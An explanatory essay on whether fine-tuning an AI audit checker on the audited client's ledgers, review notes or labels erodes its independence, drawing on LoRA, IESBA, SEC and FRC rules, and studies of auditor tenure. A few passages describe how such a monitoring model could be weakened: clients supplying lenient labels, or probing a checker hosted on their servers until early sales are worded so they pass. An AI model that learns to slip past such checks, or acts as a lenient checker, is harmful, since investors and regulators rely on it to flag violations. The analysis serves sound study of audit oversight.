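# Does fine-tuning a checking agent on the checked party's data erode its independence?

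## What are a checking agent, its independence and fine-tuning?

A checking agent, or checker, is an AI system that examines an organisation's conduct or records and flags violations. In auditing, it typically has to find a few suspicious entries in a ledger of thousands or hundreds of thousands. A general-purpose checker has little information about any one organisation, so it may flag transactions that look odd in general but are normal for that organisation. An audit firm or compliance team can address this by fine-tuning the checker, which means training the existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case the organisation's own records, documents or past decisions. The fine-tuned checker may raise fewer false alarms, but it may also learn to treat the organisation's violations as normal.

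Suppose a retailer books revenue on the day it receives an order, although the goods leave its warehouse some weeks later. Its auditor trains a model on three years of the retailer's ledgers and the notes that past reviewers attached to individual entries. The ledgers are full of these early sales, and reviewers' notes on them usually end in some version of "as in prior years, no exception". But under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers* (2014), or IFRS 15, a company recognises revenue when it satisfies its promise to transfer goods or services. BDO's *IFRS 15 In Practice*, an accounting network's guide, ties that moment to the customer's obtaining control of the goods. An order alone doesn't transfer control, so the retailer is booking the revenue too early.

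Human auditors have approved something very close to this. The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, charged the former finance chief of International Commercial Television (ICTV), a skin care retailer, with reporting sales of products still in the company's warehouse. The SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions* (2011), which the outside auditors settled without admitting or denying the findings, found that ICTV mostly booked revenue when it received pre-orders from the Home Shopping Network, a television channel, for future broadcasts. ICTV still owned each unit until the channel had sold it on air and it had shipped. In 2007 ICTV recorded seven such sales, worth $2.8 million, all of them too early. After it corrected these and other errors, its 2007 profit of $1.5 million became a loss of $1.1 million.

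The auditors' worksheet on receivables noted that the channel bought product before the broadcasts, that "The Company records the sale at this time", and that the channel paid once the product had sold. The partner in charge signed off on the papers. A second partner understood that the arrangement raised a revenue question but, the SEC found, did not research it. Nobody trained a model on those papers, so the case is evidence only about people. But working papers are the kind of data an audit firm has on file. If the firm had trained a model on these, the training data would have included an accurate description of the violation along with a partner's approval.

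In the invented case, the retailer is the client, meaning the organisation being checked, whether or not it pays for the check. The outside standard is the rule that the checker should apply and that someone other than the client sets. Here it is IFRS 15, but it could also be a law or a policy. A violation is anything that breaches the outside standard, whatever the client thinks of it. The client's norms are what it treats as acceptable in practice, which here means booking revenue when the order is placed. Norm absorption occurs when training on the client's data moves the checker's judgements from the outside standard towards those norms.

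A client's norms can differ from its written policies. In its complaint against ICTV, the SEC (2010) alleged that the early booking violated the company's own accounting policies. The SEC (2020) also alleged that Revolution Lighting, a Connecticut manufacturer, had for almost four years booked sales much earlier than either the accounting rules or its written policies allowed. Since a company can have sound policies and not follow them, it matters a good deal whether a checker learns from the policies or from the company's actual practice.

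### What independence means for a model

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) code of ethics divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind is the state of mind that lets an auditor reach a conclusion "without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgment". Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

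The drafters were writing about people, and it is not clear that a model has a state of mind in their sense. A workable substitute is to compare the checker's verdicts. An evaluator can show the checker the same early sale, under the same contract, twice, once as an entry from a company where early booking is routine and once as an entry from a company where it is unheard of. If the facts that matter under IFRS 15 are the same, the verdict should be the same. A checker that passes the sale only in the first company has judged it by the client's norms instead of the outside standard.

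A checker can lose the appearance of independence even if its judgment hasn't changed. Suppose the retailer's auditor shows, with good tests, that the adapted checker catches everything it used to catch. An investor who hears that the auditor trained it on notes shaped by the retailer's own explanations might still reasonably distrust it. Conversely, the checker's judgment may have shifted while it still appears independent, because nobody outside the firm knows about the training. Experiments on the checker mainly provide evidence about its actual independence, while its apparent independence depends on what an informed outsider would think of the whole arrangement.

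An auditor can know a client well without losing independence. The IESBA code lists familiarity with a client among other circumstances that might compromise judgement, but the same passage directs accountants to use their knowledge of the client's industry and business to find risks of misstatement. An auditor who doesn't know how the retailer ships its goods will not notice that revenue has been recorded too early. Adaptation has to supply facts about the client without also passing on what the client tolerates, and a ledger contains both.

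### How fine-tuning changes a checker

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, set out the usual procedure for a language model. Training starts from a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, already encode a great deal of general text. The trainer supplies pairs: an input *x*, such as a sales entry with its dates and contract terms, and a target output *y*, such as the reviewer's conclusion. For each pair the model computes the probability of every successive piece of *y*, given *x* and the pieces before it. Training seeks to make these probabilities high, or, put the other way round, to make a loss low:

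$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples.

For one of the retailer's early sales, the base checker, meaning the model before any training on the client's data, might give the answer "no exception" a probability of 0.2, because it has some grasp of the accounting rule. The reviewer's note reads "no exception", so the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. It falls to about 0.11 once training has raised the probability to 0.9. In the simplest version, where the model picks between two answers, training pushes up the score behind the recorded answer in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives that answer. That difference is 0.8 for the disputed sale and 0.05 for an entry the base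 checker would have passed with 95% confidence.

So the entries where the base checker and the reviewers disagree have the most influence on training. Some of these disagreements are false alarms that the reviewers rightly dismissed, which fine-tuning is meant to correct. Others are violations that the reviewers let through. The loss has no term for the outside standard, so for a given starting probability it is the same in both cases. Because the same weights process every entry, the change can also affect how the checker judges sales that nobody reviewed.

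Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, and Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a cheaper way. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction made of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Training changes only *A* and *B*. If $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, it has about 151 million weights. At rank 4, *B* has four columns and *A* has four rows, so the correction has 98,304 weights, about 0.07% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the adapted checker is identical to the base checker until training begins. *BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian variant, still describes the same frozen matrix and pair of factors.

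Adapters take up so little storage that an audit firm could keep a separate one for every client and swap them as needed. For GPT-3, a model that takes up 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues reduced the trained part to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions therefore need about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An adapter can still change the checker's judgement while the base weights stay frozen, because the layer's output is the sum of the frozen term and the correction *BA*, and a small correction in the right place can reverse a verdict. Freezing does guarantee that the base checker can be recovered by subtracting *BA* and then compared with the adapted version. No such comparison is possible with a human auditor who has spent ten years on the same account.

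### Client documents in the prompt

A checker can also use client material without being trained on it. The auditor can paste the retailer's contracts into the prompt, or a retrieval component can search a store of documents and insert the relevant passages. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, lists internal policies, prior working papers and, with authorisation, the audited company's own data among the sources an audit tool may consult this way. Firms already do some of this. Bloomberg Government's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* mentions a planning tool at PwC that pulls in records from the previous audit.

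Inserting a memo into the agent's context leaves its weights unchanged, so a reviewer can read the memo, take it out and run the check again, or put the text of IFRS 15 beside it. After fine-tuning, a reviewer can't take out one misleading note for a single run, because its effect is spread across the weight changes along with the effects of thousands of others. Removing the whole adapter is easy, but it also removes the useful knowledge.

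Documents in a prompt can still mislead a model. In one example from the FRC, an auditor uploads last year's memo, parts of which are out of date, and the output misses important considerations as a result. A memo that defends early booking might similarly sway a checker for as long as it stays in the prompt. The FRC still suggests that access to tools or better prompts may in many cases be preferable to fine-tuning, which can worsen performance outside the area of training and undermine reliance on the vendor's tests. The guidance's examples of what fine-tuning can do don't include absorbing a client's tolerances.

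### Three kinds of client data

"Training on the client's data" covers several different things, and the retailer's files contain all of them.

Ledgers, invoices and shipping logs are records of practice, which show what the client did but not whether it was right. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) explains why auditors use them. Genuine misstatements are rare and almost never labelled, so the natural tool is a detector that learns the regularities of the entries and scores each one by how far it departs from them. Such detectors usually learn from the ledger directly, but the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning an existing model on it. *GL.ai* (2018), PwC's brochure for an early commercial version, explains that activity may be unusual because of "a combination that rarely occurs". The retailer's early sales occur every week, so they would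 not be unusual in this sense. The risk with records of practice is contamination, which means that data the trainer assumes to be normal contains unmarked violations.

Past decisions on what to flag, such as review notes, dismissed alerts and approved exceptions, are a more direct route because they contain a verdict. A model trained on them learns to reproduce those decisions, including any leniency in them. The effect depends heavily on who made the decisions. PwC's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform the detection of fraud* describes training algorithms to replicate the decision-making of the firm's expert auditors, drawing on its global experience. The review notes on the retailer, by contrast, come from a handful of people on one engagement who had heard the finance department's explanations many times. Notes written by the retailer's own compliance staff would be even closer to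 the client's norms.

The remaining kind of data is prose, such as policies, memos, training slides and emails, which can contain reasons. A memo might argue that a confirmed order is as good as a sale, and a model that picks up the argument could apply it to transactions unlike any in the ledger. But policies may also be the soundest material in the archive. By the SEC's account, Revolution Lighting's written revenue policy was stricter than its conduct, so if its auditor had trained a checker on that policy alone, the checker would have been trained on the stricter standard. The SEC's complaint also alleges that an executive gave the auditor backdated documents, so a client that wants to deceive its auditor could also corrupt the training data.

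### The question in testable form

Erosion means that the adapted checker misses more of this client's violations, judged by the outside standard, than the base checker does. The base checker need not be especially good, and may already miss a third of the early sales.

A rise in misses could still have more than one cause, and a fall in flags might be welcome. A hypothetical test set of 1,000 entries helps to separate the cases. It contains 20 early sales, 30 violations that the retailer does not tolerate (such as duplicate payments) and 950 acceptable entries.

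| Checker | Early sales flagged (of 20) | Other violations flagged (of 30) | Acceptable entries flagged (of 950) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checker | 16 | 24 | 190 | 80.0% |
| Adapted, justified fall in false alarms | 16 | 24 | 57 | 93.3% |
| Adapted, general loss of skill | 10 | 15 | 190 | 78.5% |
| Adapted, norm absorption | 4 | 24 | 57 | 92.1% |

A general loss of skill reduces detection of all kinds of problems, and it would probably show on other companies' records too. One cause is forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability during later training, which can happen even when the new data contain nothing objectionable. Norm absorption instead causes misses mainly on the things the client tolerates. If detection and false alarms both fell everywhere, the checker might be requiring more evidence before it flags anything, which changes its criterion but not its sensitivity.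 Real results will often combine several of these effects.

In the last row, overall accuracy rises by twelve points and the number of flags falls from 230 to 85. The audit team would probably be pleased, but the checker has stopped catching most of the early sales. Aggregate scores hide this kind of problem in practice too. On the largest client ledger that Gronewald and colleagues tested, with about 280,000 entries, three detectors each placed an average of 98 planted anomalies among their top 100 entries. At least 95.8 of those 98 were of a single type, entries in accounts that the company had never used. As far as anyone can tell, these detectors had not absorbed anyone's tolerances, but a count of hits could not have revealed it if they had.

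Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would mean training a checker on a real client's practices and then counting the violations it misses. The correct answers would have to come from outside the client's files. If they came from the client's old review notes, a checker that had learned the client's norms would score better than one that had not.

Writing that key takes accounting judgement, because early booking is not always wrong. In a "bill and hold" sale, the seller invoices the customer but temporarily keeps the goods, and control can pass to the customer before anything ships. A base checker that flags every such sale raises false alarms, and learning about the client's real contracts should stop them. But according to the SEC, Revolution Lighting used the same label for sales it had not completed. Genuine and incomplete sales may look identical in the ledger, so the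 key has to come from the contracts.

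## What do audit-independence rules say about a model trained on client data?

Audit-independence rules mostly concern what people own, whom they work with, whose work they judge and how long they have judged it. None of the rules below mentions a checker fine-tuned on the audited company's data, so a firm that builds one has to work out from the rules' wording and purpose whether they apply. That depends a good deal on who trains the checker and who supplies the labels, meaning the verdicts it learns to reproduce.

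### The five threats

IESBA's code of ethics groups the things that can distort an accountant's judgement into five threats. A self-interest threat exists when a financial or other interest might influence the accountant, as when a firm depends on one client for much of its income. A self-review threat exists when accountants rely on something they or their colleagues judged or produced earlier, and so may not evaluate it properly. An advocacy threat exists when an accountant promotes a client's position so far that objectivity suffers, as might happen when an auditor argues the client's case in a tax dispute. Familiarity threats come from long or close relationships, which can make an accountant too sympathetic to a client or too accepting of its work. Intimidation threats come from pressure, such as a finance director's hint that the company might look for another auditor.

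An accountant who spots a threat has to decide whether a reasonable and informed third party would find it acceptable. If not, the accountant can remove the interest or relationship that causes it, apply a safeguard (an action that reduces the threat to an acceptable level), or turn the work down. For someone who has spent too long on one account, IESBA suggests safeguards that change who does the work or who reviews it: moving that person off the team, changing their role, or having someone from outside the team review their work.

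Most of the threats are easy to identify in the case of the retailer's checker. Every false alarm takes up the audit firm's staff time, so the firm has a financial interest in a model that raises fewer of them. A finance director who is tired of answering queries may press the firm to retrain it. But these pressures act on the people who choose the training data and the alert threshold, and the code already covers those people. Familiarity and self-review are harder to locate, because training could make a model too accepting of the client's work even if everyone who handled the model was scrupulous.

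### Hard rules and rotation

Regulators prohibit some services and relationships outright rather than letting the auditor weigh threats and safeguards. Under the general test in Rule 2-01 of the US SEC's Regulation S-X, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor can't exercise objective and impartial judgement. The SEC considers whether the arrangement gives auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, has auditors checking their own work, puts them in the position of management, or makes them the client's advocate. The rule also lists services that an auditor may not sell to an audit client, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, outsourced internal audit and management functions.

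Time limits, the other main kind of hard rule, apply to listed companies and, outside the US, to other "public interest entities" such as banks and insurers.

| Rule | Who must step down | Longest term | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 2-01 | Lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| SEC Rule 2-01 | Certain other audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| IESBA code | Engagement partner | 7 years | 5 years |
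| IESBA code | Engagement quality reviewer | 7 years | 3 years |
| IESBA code | Other key audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU Regulation 537/2014 | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU Regulation 537/2014 | The audit firm | 10 years; member states may allow 20 with a public tender or 24 with a joint audit | 4 years |

In the UK, legislation from June 2016 requires public interest entities to put their audit out to tender at least every ten years and to change auditor at least every twenty, according to an FRC document on audit tendering. The US has no equivalent limit for audit firms.

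Rotation limits apply to partners and firms. If an audit firm keeps the same client for twenty years, the rotation rules would allow it to use the same checking model, fine-tuned on that client's data, throughout.

Whether that matters depends on what rotation is for. It is meant to end a relationship before the partner becomes too fond of the client or too anxious to keep it, and to bring in someone who has not already accepted the client's explanations. (The research on whether long tenure harms audits is about people, and its findings are mixed.) A model has no relationship to end in the ordinary sense, so only the second purpose is a reason to rotate one.

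### What the technology revisions changed

IESBA's *Technology-related Revisions to the Code* (2023) clarifies when a firm may provide a technology-related service to a company it audits. The revisions took effect on 15 December 2024, and their independence provisions apply to audits of periods that begin on or after that date. The UK regulator had supported the additions on licensing technology and on technology-related services in a comment letter, FRC's *Proposed Technology-related Revisions to the Code* (2022). ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, added technology revisions to its own code on 1 July 2025, according to a law firm's briefing, Kingsley Napley's *Tech-Driven, Ethically Bound* (2025).

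Three of the changes bear on a checker trained on client data, and the first comes closest to settling the matter. Paragraph 300.6 A2 gives, as an example of a self-review threat, the use of technology that was designed or developed using the knowledge, expertise or judgement of the accountant or the firm. Two accountancy bodies, ACCA and CA ANZ, supported the draft paragraph in their *Submission on IESBA’s ED Proposed Technology-related Revisions to the Code* (2022) because it would help accountants identify threats when they rely on a technology's output. A model trained on an audit team's review notes literally fits the description. But IESBA says such circumstances *might* create a threat, so the firm still has to judge how serious any threat is.

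IESBA also asks accountants who use a technology's output to decide whether that output suits the purpose. The factors include whether the technology has been tested for that use and whether its inputs are appropriate, including the data and any related decisions. Three years of notes that approve early sales would be a poor input by that measure, but someone would have to notice the problem with them.

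The remaining change is about confidentiality. An accountant who wants the client's permission to use confidential information should explain the purpose, and IESBA gives technology development as an example. So the code provides for firms building tools from client data with the client's informed agreement. Requiring that agreement protects the client's secrets, but it doesn't protect investors from a lenient checker, because a client with lenient accounting would have reason to agree.

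The next provisions, due in December 2026, are unlikely to change any of this. According to IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025), the board issued the current volume in October 2025 with revisions on tax planning already in force. IESBA's *2025 Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) prints the provisions on sustainability and on using an external expert at the back, and most of them take effect on 15 December 2026. The expert provisions are a useful comparison for a model trained on client data. Before using an outside expert's work, an accountant will have to evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, and in an audit this includes asking about the expert's ties to the client. A valuer trained entirely by the client's finance department would have to explain that connection. IESBA covers the output of technology separately,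 and those provisions focus more on whether the output is fit for purpose than on ties to the client.

IESBA has also issued guidance on emerging technologies. ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026) summarises it as seven characteristics that can make ethical decisions harder, including opacity, autonomy, scalability and speed. Opacity and scalability both matter for the retailer's checker, because one reviewer's mistaken note can spread to every similar entry, and nobody can see this by reading the model's weights.

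### The FRC's guidance on fine-tuning and on sharing insights

The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, addressed fine-tuning by audit firms in its March 2026 guidance. The accompanying announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The FRC accepts that fine-tuning on a curated dataset can give a model specialist knowledge and encourage particular behaviours. It warns that fine-tuning may worsen performance outside the area of training and make it harder to rely on the vendor's tests, that vendors may not permit fine-tuning of their latest models, and that the work may be expensive.

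Suppose the base checker's vendor has shown, on thousands of contracts, that the checker detects revenue recorded too early. Those results apply to the weights the vendor tested. They may still hold after the audit firm adds an adapter trained on the retailer's files, but the firm isn't entitled to assume that they do.

The FRC (2025) reviewed how the six largest firms certify new tools before auditors use them. Under the March guidance, a firm certifies a tool for a particular use and applies professional judgement to decide how broadly to define that use. That choice matters when each client has its own adapter. A firm with a hundred clients could certify its training method once, on a few sample companies, but this would provide little evidence that the retailer's adapter still catches early sales. Certifying all hundred adapters would test this directly but cost much more.

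The FRC's March guidance covers only risks to audit quality on the engagements where a firm uses the tool. Norm absorption would fall within that scope as a deficient output, because a checker that passes sales recorded too early gives wrong answers. The passage on fine-tuning does not mention independence. A firm could therefore follow it carefully and conclude that the checker is accurate enough without asking whether an informed investor would object to how the firm trained it. The FRC makes clear in its announcement that the human auditor remains accountable whatever tool the firm uses.

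The FRC issued guidance on auditor independence on 16 November 2026, after auditors asked for help in applying its Ethical Standard. Wraight (2026) reports in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* that the guidance explains existing requirements and adds no new ones. It covers auditors passing technology-derived insights to a client's management or board, and giving them access to technology so that they can produce insights themselves.

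The FRC discusses four threats to auditor independence. The management threat, which is not among IESBA's five, is that the auditor ends up helping to run the company. The self-review threat arises if the auditor later has to audit something that its own insight helped to shape. Wraight illustrates the self-interest threat with insights from proprietary technology that the client may lack, because the auditor may seem to be showing off the technology as a "basis for winning future work". The familiarity threat is that an auditor who regularly offers insights on subjects unrelated to the audit may look too close to management. Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, adds that the FRC sees greater risk where the work behind an insight was not part of the audit. The FRC sees no threat to independence in reporting what auditing standards require the auditor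 to report, such as a weakness in internal controls.

In both activities the auditor supplies something to the client, whereas training on client data runs the other way. But both can happen in one arrangement. Suppose the audit firm gives the retailer's finance staff a screen that shows the checker's alerts, and the staff click "dismiss" on the ones they consider mistaken. The firm has now given the client access to its technology, which the November guidance covers. If the firm then trains the next version on those clicks, the client's judgments also shape the checker, and the guidance's stated scope does not extend to that step.

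### When the auditor trains on the client's records

In the simplest arrangement, the audit firm itself fine-tunes the checker on the retailer's ledgers and the audit team's review notes, and uses it only for the audit.

The wording of the IESBA code reasonably supports treating training on client data as a familiarity threat. Section 540, on long association, lists three things an auditor can become too familiar with: the client and its operations, its senior management, and the financial statements or the financial information underlying them. The third can occur without any friendship, because a person who has looked at the same figures for years may stop noticing what is odd about them. Training on three years of ledgers is a concentrated form of association with financial information, and norm absorption has the same result that IESBA fears, an auditor who accepts the client's work too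 readily.

However, the same section describes the association as an individual's, and its safeguards only make sense for individuals. Auditors on repeat audits have also always carried knowledge forward by reading the previous year's working papers, and nobody treats those papers as a familiarity problem. If all reuse of earlier judgements created a serious self-review threat, every repeat audit would have one.

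The filing cabinet comparison seems weaker given how auditors are supposed to use old papers. International Standard on Auditing 315 requires auditors who want to use information from earlier audits to evaluate whether it is still relevant and reliable. A new manager on the retailer's audit can read "as in prior years, no exception" in a memo, pull the contract and discover that the customer did not control the goods. A fine-tuned model contains no separate note to follow up, so the firm would have to check the notes' conclusions against IFRS 15 before training.

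The self-review threat probably applies, because IESBA's own example describes technology built from the firm's judgement. The familiarity threat probably applies only by analogy, if at all. Which threat applies may not make much difference in practice, since the accountable partner has to decide whether the output is fit to rely on in either case. A partner who never tested the adapter against the outside standard would have little evidence to show a regulator.

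What happens when that partner rotates off? Much depends on which notes the firm keeps in the training set. Suppose each year of the audit adds the same number of notes and the firm discards none. After a partner's *m* years and a successor's *n* years, the predecessor's share of the notes is

$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

Under the SEC's five-year limit, the predecessor's team accounts for five-sixths of the notes at the end of the successor's first year and half when the successor has to leave. If the firm keeps only the latest three years of notes, the old team's are gone after the successor's third year. Even then, retraining from the old adapter instead of the base checker could preserve some of their effect.

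A new partner can still help, because someone who did not approve the early sales has less to lose by questioning them and may ask to see the base checker's results next to the adapted checker's. But the new partner focuses on the entries that the checker flags. If the adapted checker passes the early sales, the new partner may never examine them, and the partner's approval of the unflagged entries may go into the next training set. Changing the audit firm is more effective in this arrangement, since the adapter normally stays with the old firm and the new one starts from its own base checker.

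### When the client supplies the labels

The threat to independence looks greater if the audit firm runs the training but the retailer's staff decide which past alerts were mistaken. The firm may have good reasons to ask them, because they know things like a strange-looking credit in March being an annual supplier rebate, which an auditor might spend an hour finding out.

A defender of this arrangement can say that auditors routinely ask management why an entry exists, hear an explanation from someone in finance, and decide whether to believe it. Labels are the same kind of explanation, supplied in bulk. On this view, no special independence rule is needed because the rules on audit evidence already cover the problem. An auditor should not normally base a conclusion on management's word alone, and would sample the labels and check them against contracts and delivery records.

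That is a fair answer for a firm that does check them. But a label has a broader effect than an ordinary explanation. When the finance director says that one order was as good as a sale, the auditor can accept it for that order and ask again next time. A label of "acceptable" on the same order can affect how the checker treats orders in general, including next year's, which nobody has explained yet. The client thus gains some influence over where the auditor will look. A reasonable investor would probably find that harder to accept than a long conversation with the finance director, even if every label was honest.

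The threats in IESBA's code fit the situation imperfectly. If the retailer demands control of the labels in exchange for access to its data, that is close to intimidation, which includes attempts to exert undue influence on the accountant. If the audit team accepts the labels because it has trusted the finance staff for years, the familiarity threat applies. But a team that is new to the client and under no pressure could accept the labels just to save time. The code would then apply mainly through its requirement to consider whether the technology's inputs are appropriate.

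In the US, deliberately putting false labels in the training data would seem to violate SEC Rule 13b2-2. The rule bars a company's officers and directors, and people acting under their direction, from misleading or manipulating the auditor, even indirectly, when they know or should know that this could make the financial statements materially misleading. False labels would be much like the backdated documents that the SEC alleged an executive of Revolution Lighting gave its auditor. The rule is much less likely to cover a finance department that sincerely considers early booking normal, which is the more likely problem.

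Rotation does little to change this arrangement, because the labels come from the retailer's employees, whom audit law does not require to rotate. A new partner will receive labels from the same people. Even a new audit firm may do so if the retailer offers it the old label file to get started, and the firm would then adopt several years of the client's norms in its first week.

### When the client trains or hosts the checker

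A retailer may also train a checker for its own compliance team. Audit-independence rules do not prohibit this, because the compliance team is part of the company and does not claim to be an independent auditor. The checker is one of the retailer's internal controls. It may well absorb the retailer's norms, but that is a weakness in those controls, which the outside auditor is responsible for finding.

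The difficulty begins when the auditor relies on this checker in place of its own work. One can argue that independence isn't threatened here either. The auditor hasn't changed; it has only received information from the client, as it always does, and must evaluate whether that information is reliable enough to use. Auditors may also use the work of a client's internal audit department after considering how objective and competent it is. They could assess a client-trained model in the same way, and might judge one trained on the written revenue policy rather favorably.

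But that comparison is limited because an internal auditor, unlike a model, can report to the board's audit committee over the finance director's head and be questioned about a particular decision. If the finance department picks the model's training data and threshold, and the auditor examines only the entries the model flags, the client has decided which of its own violations the auditor will see. Whether one calls the model familiar with the client then hardly matters, because the auditor has handed part of its judgement to the company it is judging. The general test in SEC Rule 2-01 would be a natural basis for objecting.

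If the audit firm built the checker and licensed it to the retailer, the rules on non-audit services also apply under IESBA's technology revisions. For a public interest entity, the firm may not provide an IT systems service that might create a self-review threat. In the US and the EU, restrictions on designing financial information systems for audit clients could also apply, depending on what the checker does. The Scottish accountancy body ICAS, in its response to an FRC discussion paper on technology, acknowledged the risk that auditors might provide such services inadvertently. This could happen if a retailer runs its auditor's checker every month and corrects what it flags, because the checker then becomes part of the retailer's controls. When the audit team tests those controls at the end of the year, it is partly testing its own firm's product, and running the same checker again will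 find very little.

Hosting is a separate issue from training. The audit firm might train the checker properly and then run it on the retailer's servers, perhaps because the ledgers are too sensitive to move. The retailer's staff could then alter the checker, or query it privately until they learn how to word an early sale so that it passes. Both risks resemble letting the client read the audit plan in advance. They are not familiarity threats, and ordinary security measures would address much of the risk. If the audit firm instead hosts systems or data on the client's behalf, IESBA treats that as taking on a management responsibility, with an exception for data that the firm receives and keeps in the course of the audit.

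A model held by the client also stays in place through every rotation the rules require. Partners leave after five or seven years and EU law eventually requires a new firm, but the checker remains on the retailer's servers with whatever it has learned. The next auditor may inherit a checker that has raised few alerts over a long period and that the finance department praises.

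## Does closeness to the client sway human auditors and unadapted models?

Rotation limits and the familiarity threat both rest on the premise that an auditor who stays close to a client for long enough will go easier on it. Researchers have tested this on financial auditors for more than thirty years and still disagree. There is much better evidence that money sways auditors. In a November 2026 experiment, nine language models that nobody had adapted to the client almost never gave way when the client's finance chief asked for a more flattering number, but two of them gave way readily to the auditor's own boss.

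### Long relationships in financial audits

An auditor who had spent eight years on the retailer's books would know how its goods move, but she might also have stopped asking questions. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, sets out the arguments for and against compulsory rotation. Supporters argue that a new auditor sees problems that a stale, routine audit programme had hidden, and that departing auditors work harder in their last year because a successor will review their files. Opponents reply that new auditors have to learn the business first and may miss material errors while they do.

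For a long time, most of the data linked longer relationships between auditors and clients to better audits. Alareeni (2018) found this pattern after pooling 71 papers from 1992 to 2017. Individual studies had linked short relationships to more fraudulent reporting, more restatements (corrections of published accounts) and fewer warnings from auditors just before a bankruptcy.

But companies with bad accounts tend to fall out with their auditors. If a tidy retailer keeps one audit firm for fifteen years while a messy one goes through five, a researcher comparing them will find better accounts where tenure is longer, even if no auditor's work ever changed. In *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024) showed that pairs of clients and auditors that stay together differ from the start from pairs that soon part, in ways that also bear on audit quality. When they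 followed each pair over time instead, they found no evidence that quality changed with tenure in either direction. Pooling 71 papers doesn't remove a bias that most of them probably share, so Alareeni's result is weaker than the number of papers suggests.

Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, found that long auditor tenure prolongs misstatements. They studied companies that later restated their accounts, measured how long the auditor had been in place when the misstatement began, and counted how many annual reports in a row were wrong. A misstatement corrected before it reached an annual report counted as zero. Because they measured tenure at the start of the misstatement, the misstatement's length can't have affected it. Misstatements lasted about 9.4% less time under short-tenure auditors than under medium-tenure ones, and 6.4% more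 under long-tenure ones. For an error that would otherwise run for two years, that is roughly two months less or six weeks more.

The effect showed up only in the first ten years of a relationship, when each extra year of tenure lengthened a misstatement by about 2%. Auditors may get used to a client fairly early and then get no more used to it, which would explain this pattern, but other explanations would fit too.

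Singer and Zhang also studied the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors regardless of the state of their books. Among companies whose misstatements began in 2000 or 2001, those of former Andersen clients ended sooner than those of similar companies that kept their auditors. This is fairly direct evidence that new auditors catch misstatements sooner. However, Andersen collapsed amid the Enron scandal, so the firms that took over its clients may have looked harder than new auditors normally would.

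Changing only the partner seems to matter less. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014, covering 3,852 partner changes. Over a partner's five-year term, fees rose and audit hours fell, but almost every measure of quality stayed flat. Their tests could have detected a yearly drift in accruals (the part of profit that doesn't come from cash) as small as 0.07% of a company's assets.

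The one exception is that companies announced more restatements in the two years after a new partner arrived. New partners catching errors that the old ones had let through would produce this pattern, but Gipper and her co-authors found little evidence overall that a fresh look helps. They suggest that five years may be too short for audit quality to decline much, or that investors, regulators and lawsuits keep US auditors careful. Neither explanation necessarily applies to a model that an audit firm keeps for twenty years.

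The University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long* describes research, co-authored by the accounting professor Monika Causholli, which found that audits of public companies got significantly better with long tenure. For private companies, the quality of the audit process declined at long tenures, and also as the auditor earned more from other services. Outside scrutiny might also explain this contrast, since long association may do more harm where fewer outsiders would notice it, but the contrast alone can't establish that.

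Florio's review covers 128 studies of compulsory rotation from 2000 to 2022. Until 2015 about as many found it harmful as beneficial. Since then beneficial results have slightly outnumbered the others, at least in Australasia, Europe and the Middle East. The results depended on the research question, the method, the country and whether partners or whole firms rotated. Few of the researchers studied independence itself.

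Many of the measures in this literature also depend on somebody finding the error. If the retailer and its auditor both regard early booking as normal, nobody restates anything, and the audit may count as good in the data. Measures based on accruals avoid part of this problem, but they are crude. So the null results could occur even if some auditors have absorbed their clients' norms so thoroughly that no one noticed.

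### Factory inspectors

Factory inspections give a more direct view, because inspectors work from a checklist and count the violations they find. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large company that checks working conditions for brands. The violations included child labour, failure to pay the minimum wage and blocked emergency exits.

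Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations (6.2 instead of an average of 6.5) when at least one member had audited the factory before, and 8% fewer (5.9) when the factory or its agent paid for the audit. Teams reported about 0.14 more violations for each extra training course that their best-trained member had taken, so the drop with a returning auditor was about as large as the difference associated with two courses.

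Two features of the design make the 4% more credible. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and allowed for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. A second audit found nearly one fewer violation than the first. The auditing company also assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to factories that were already improving.

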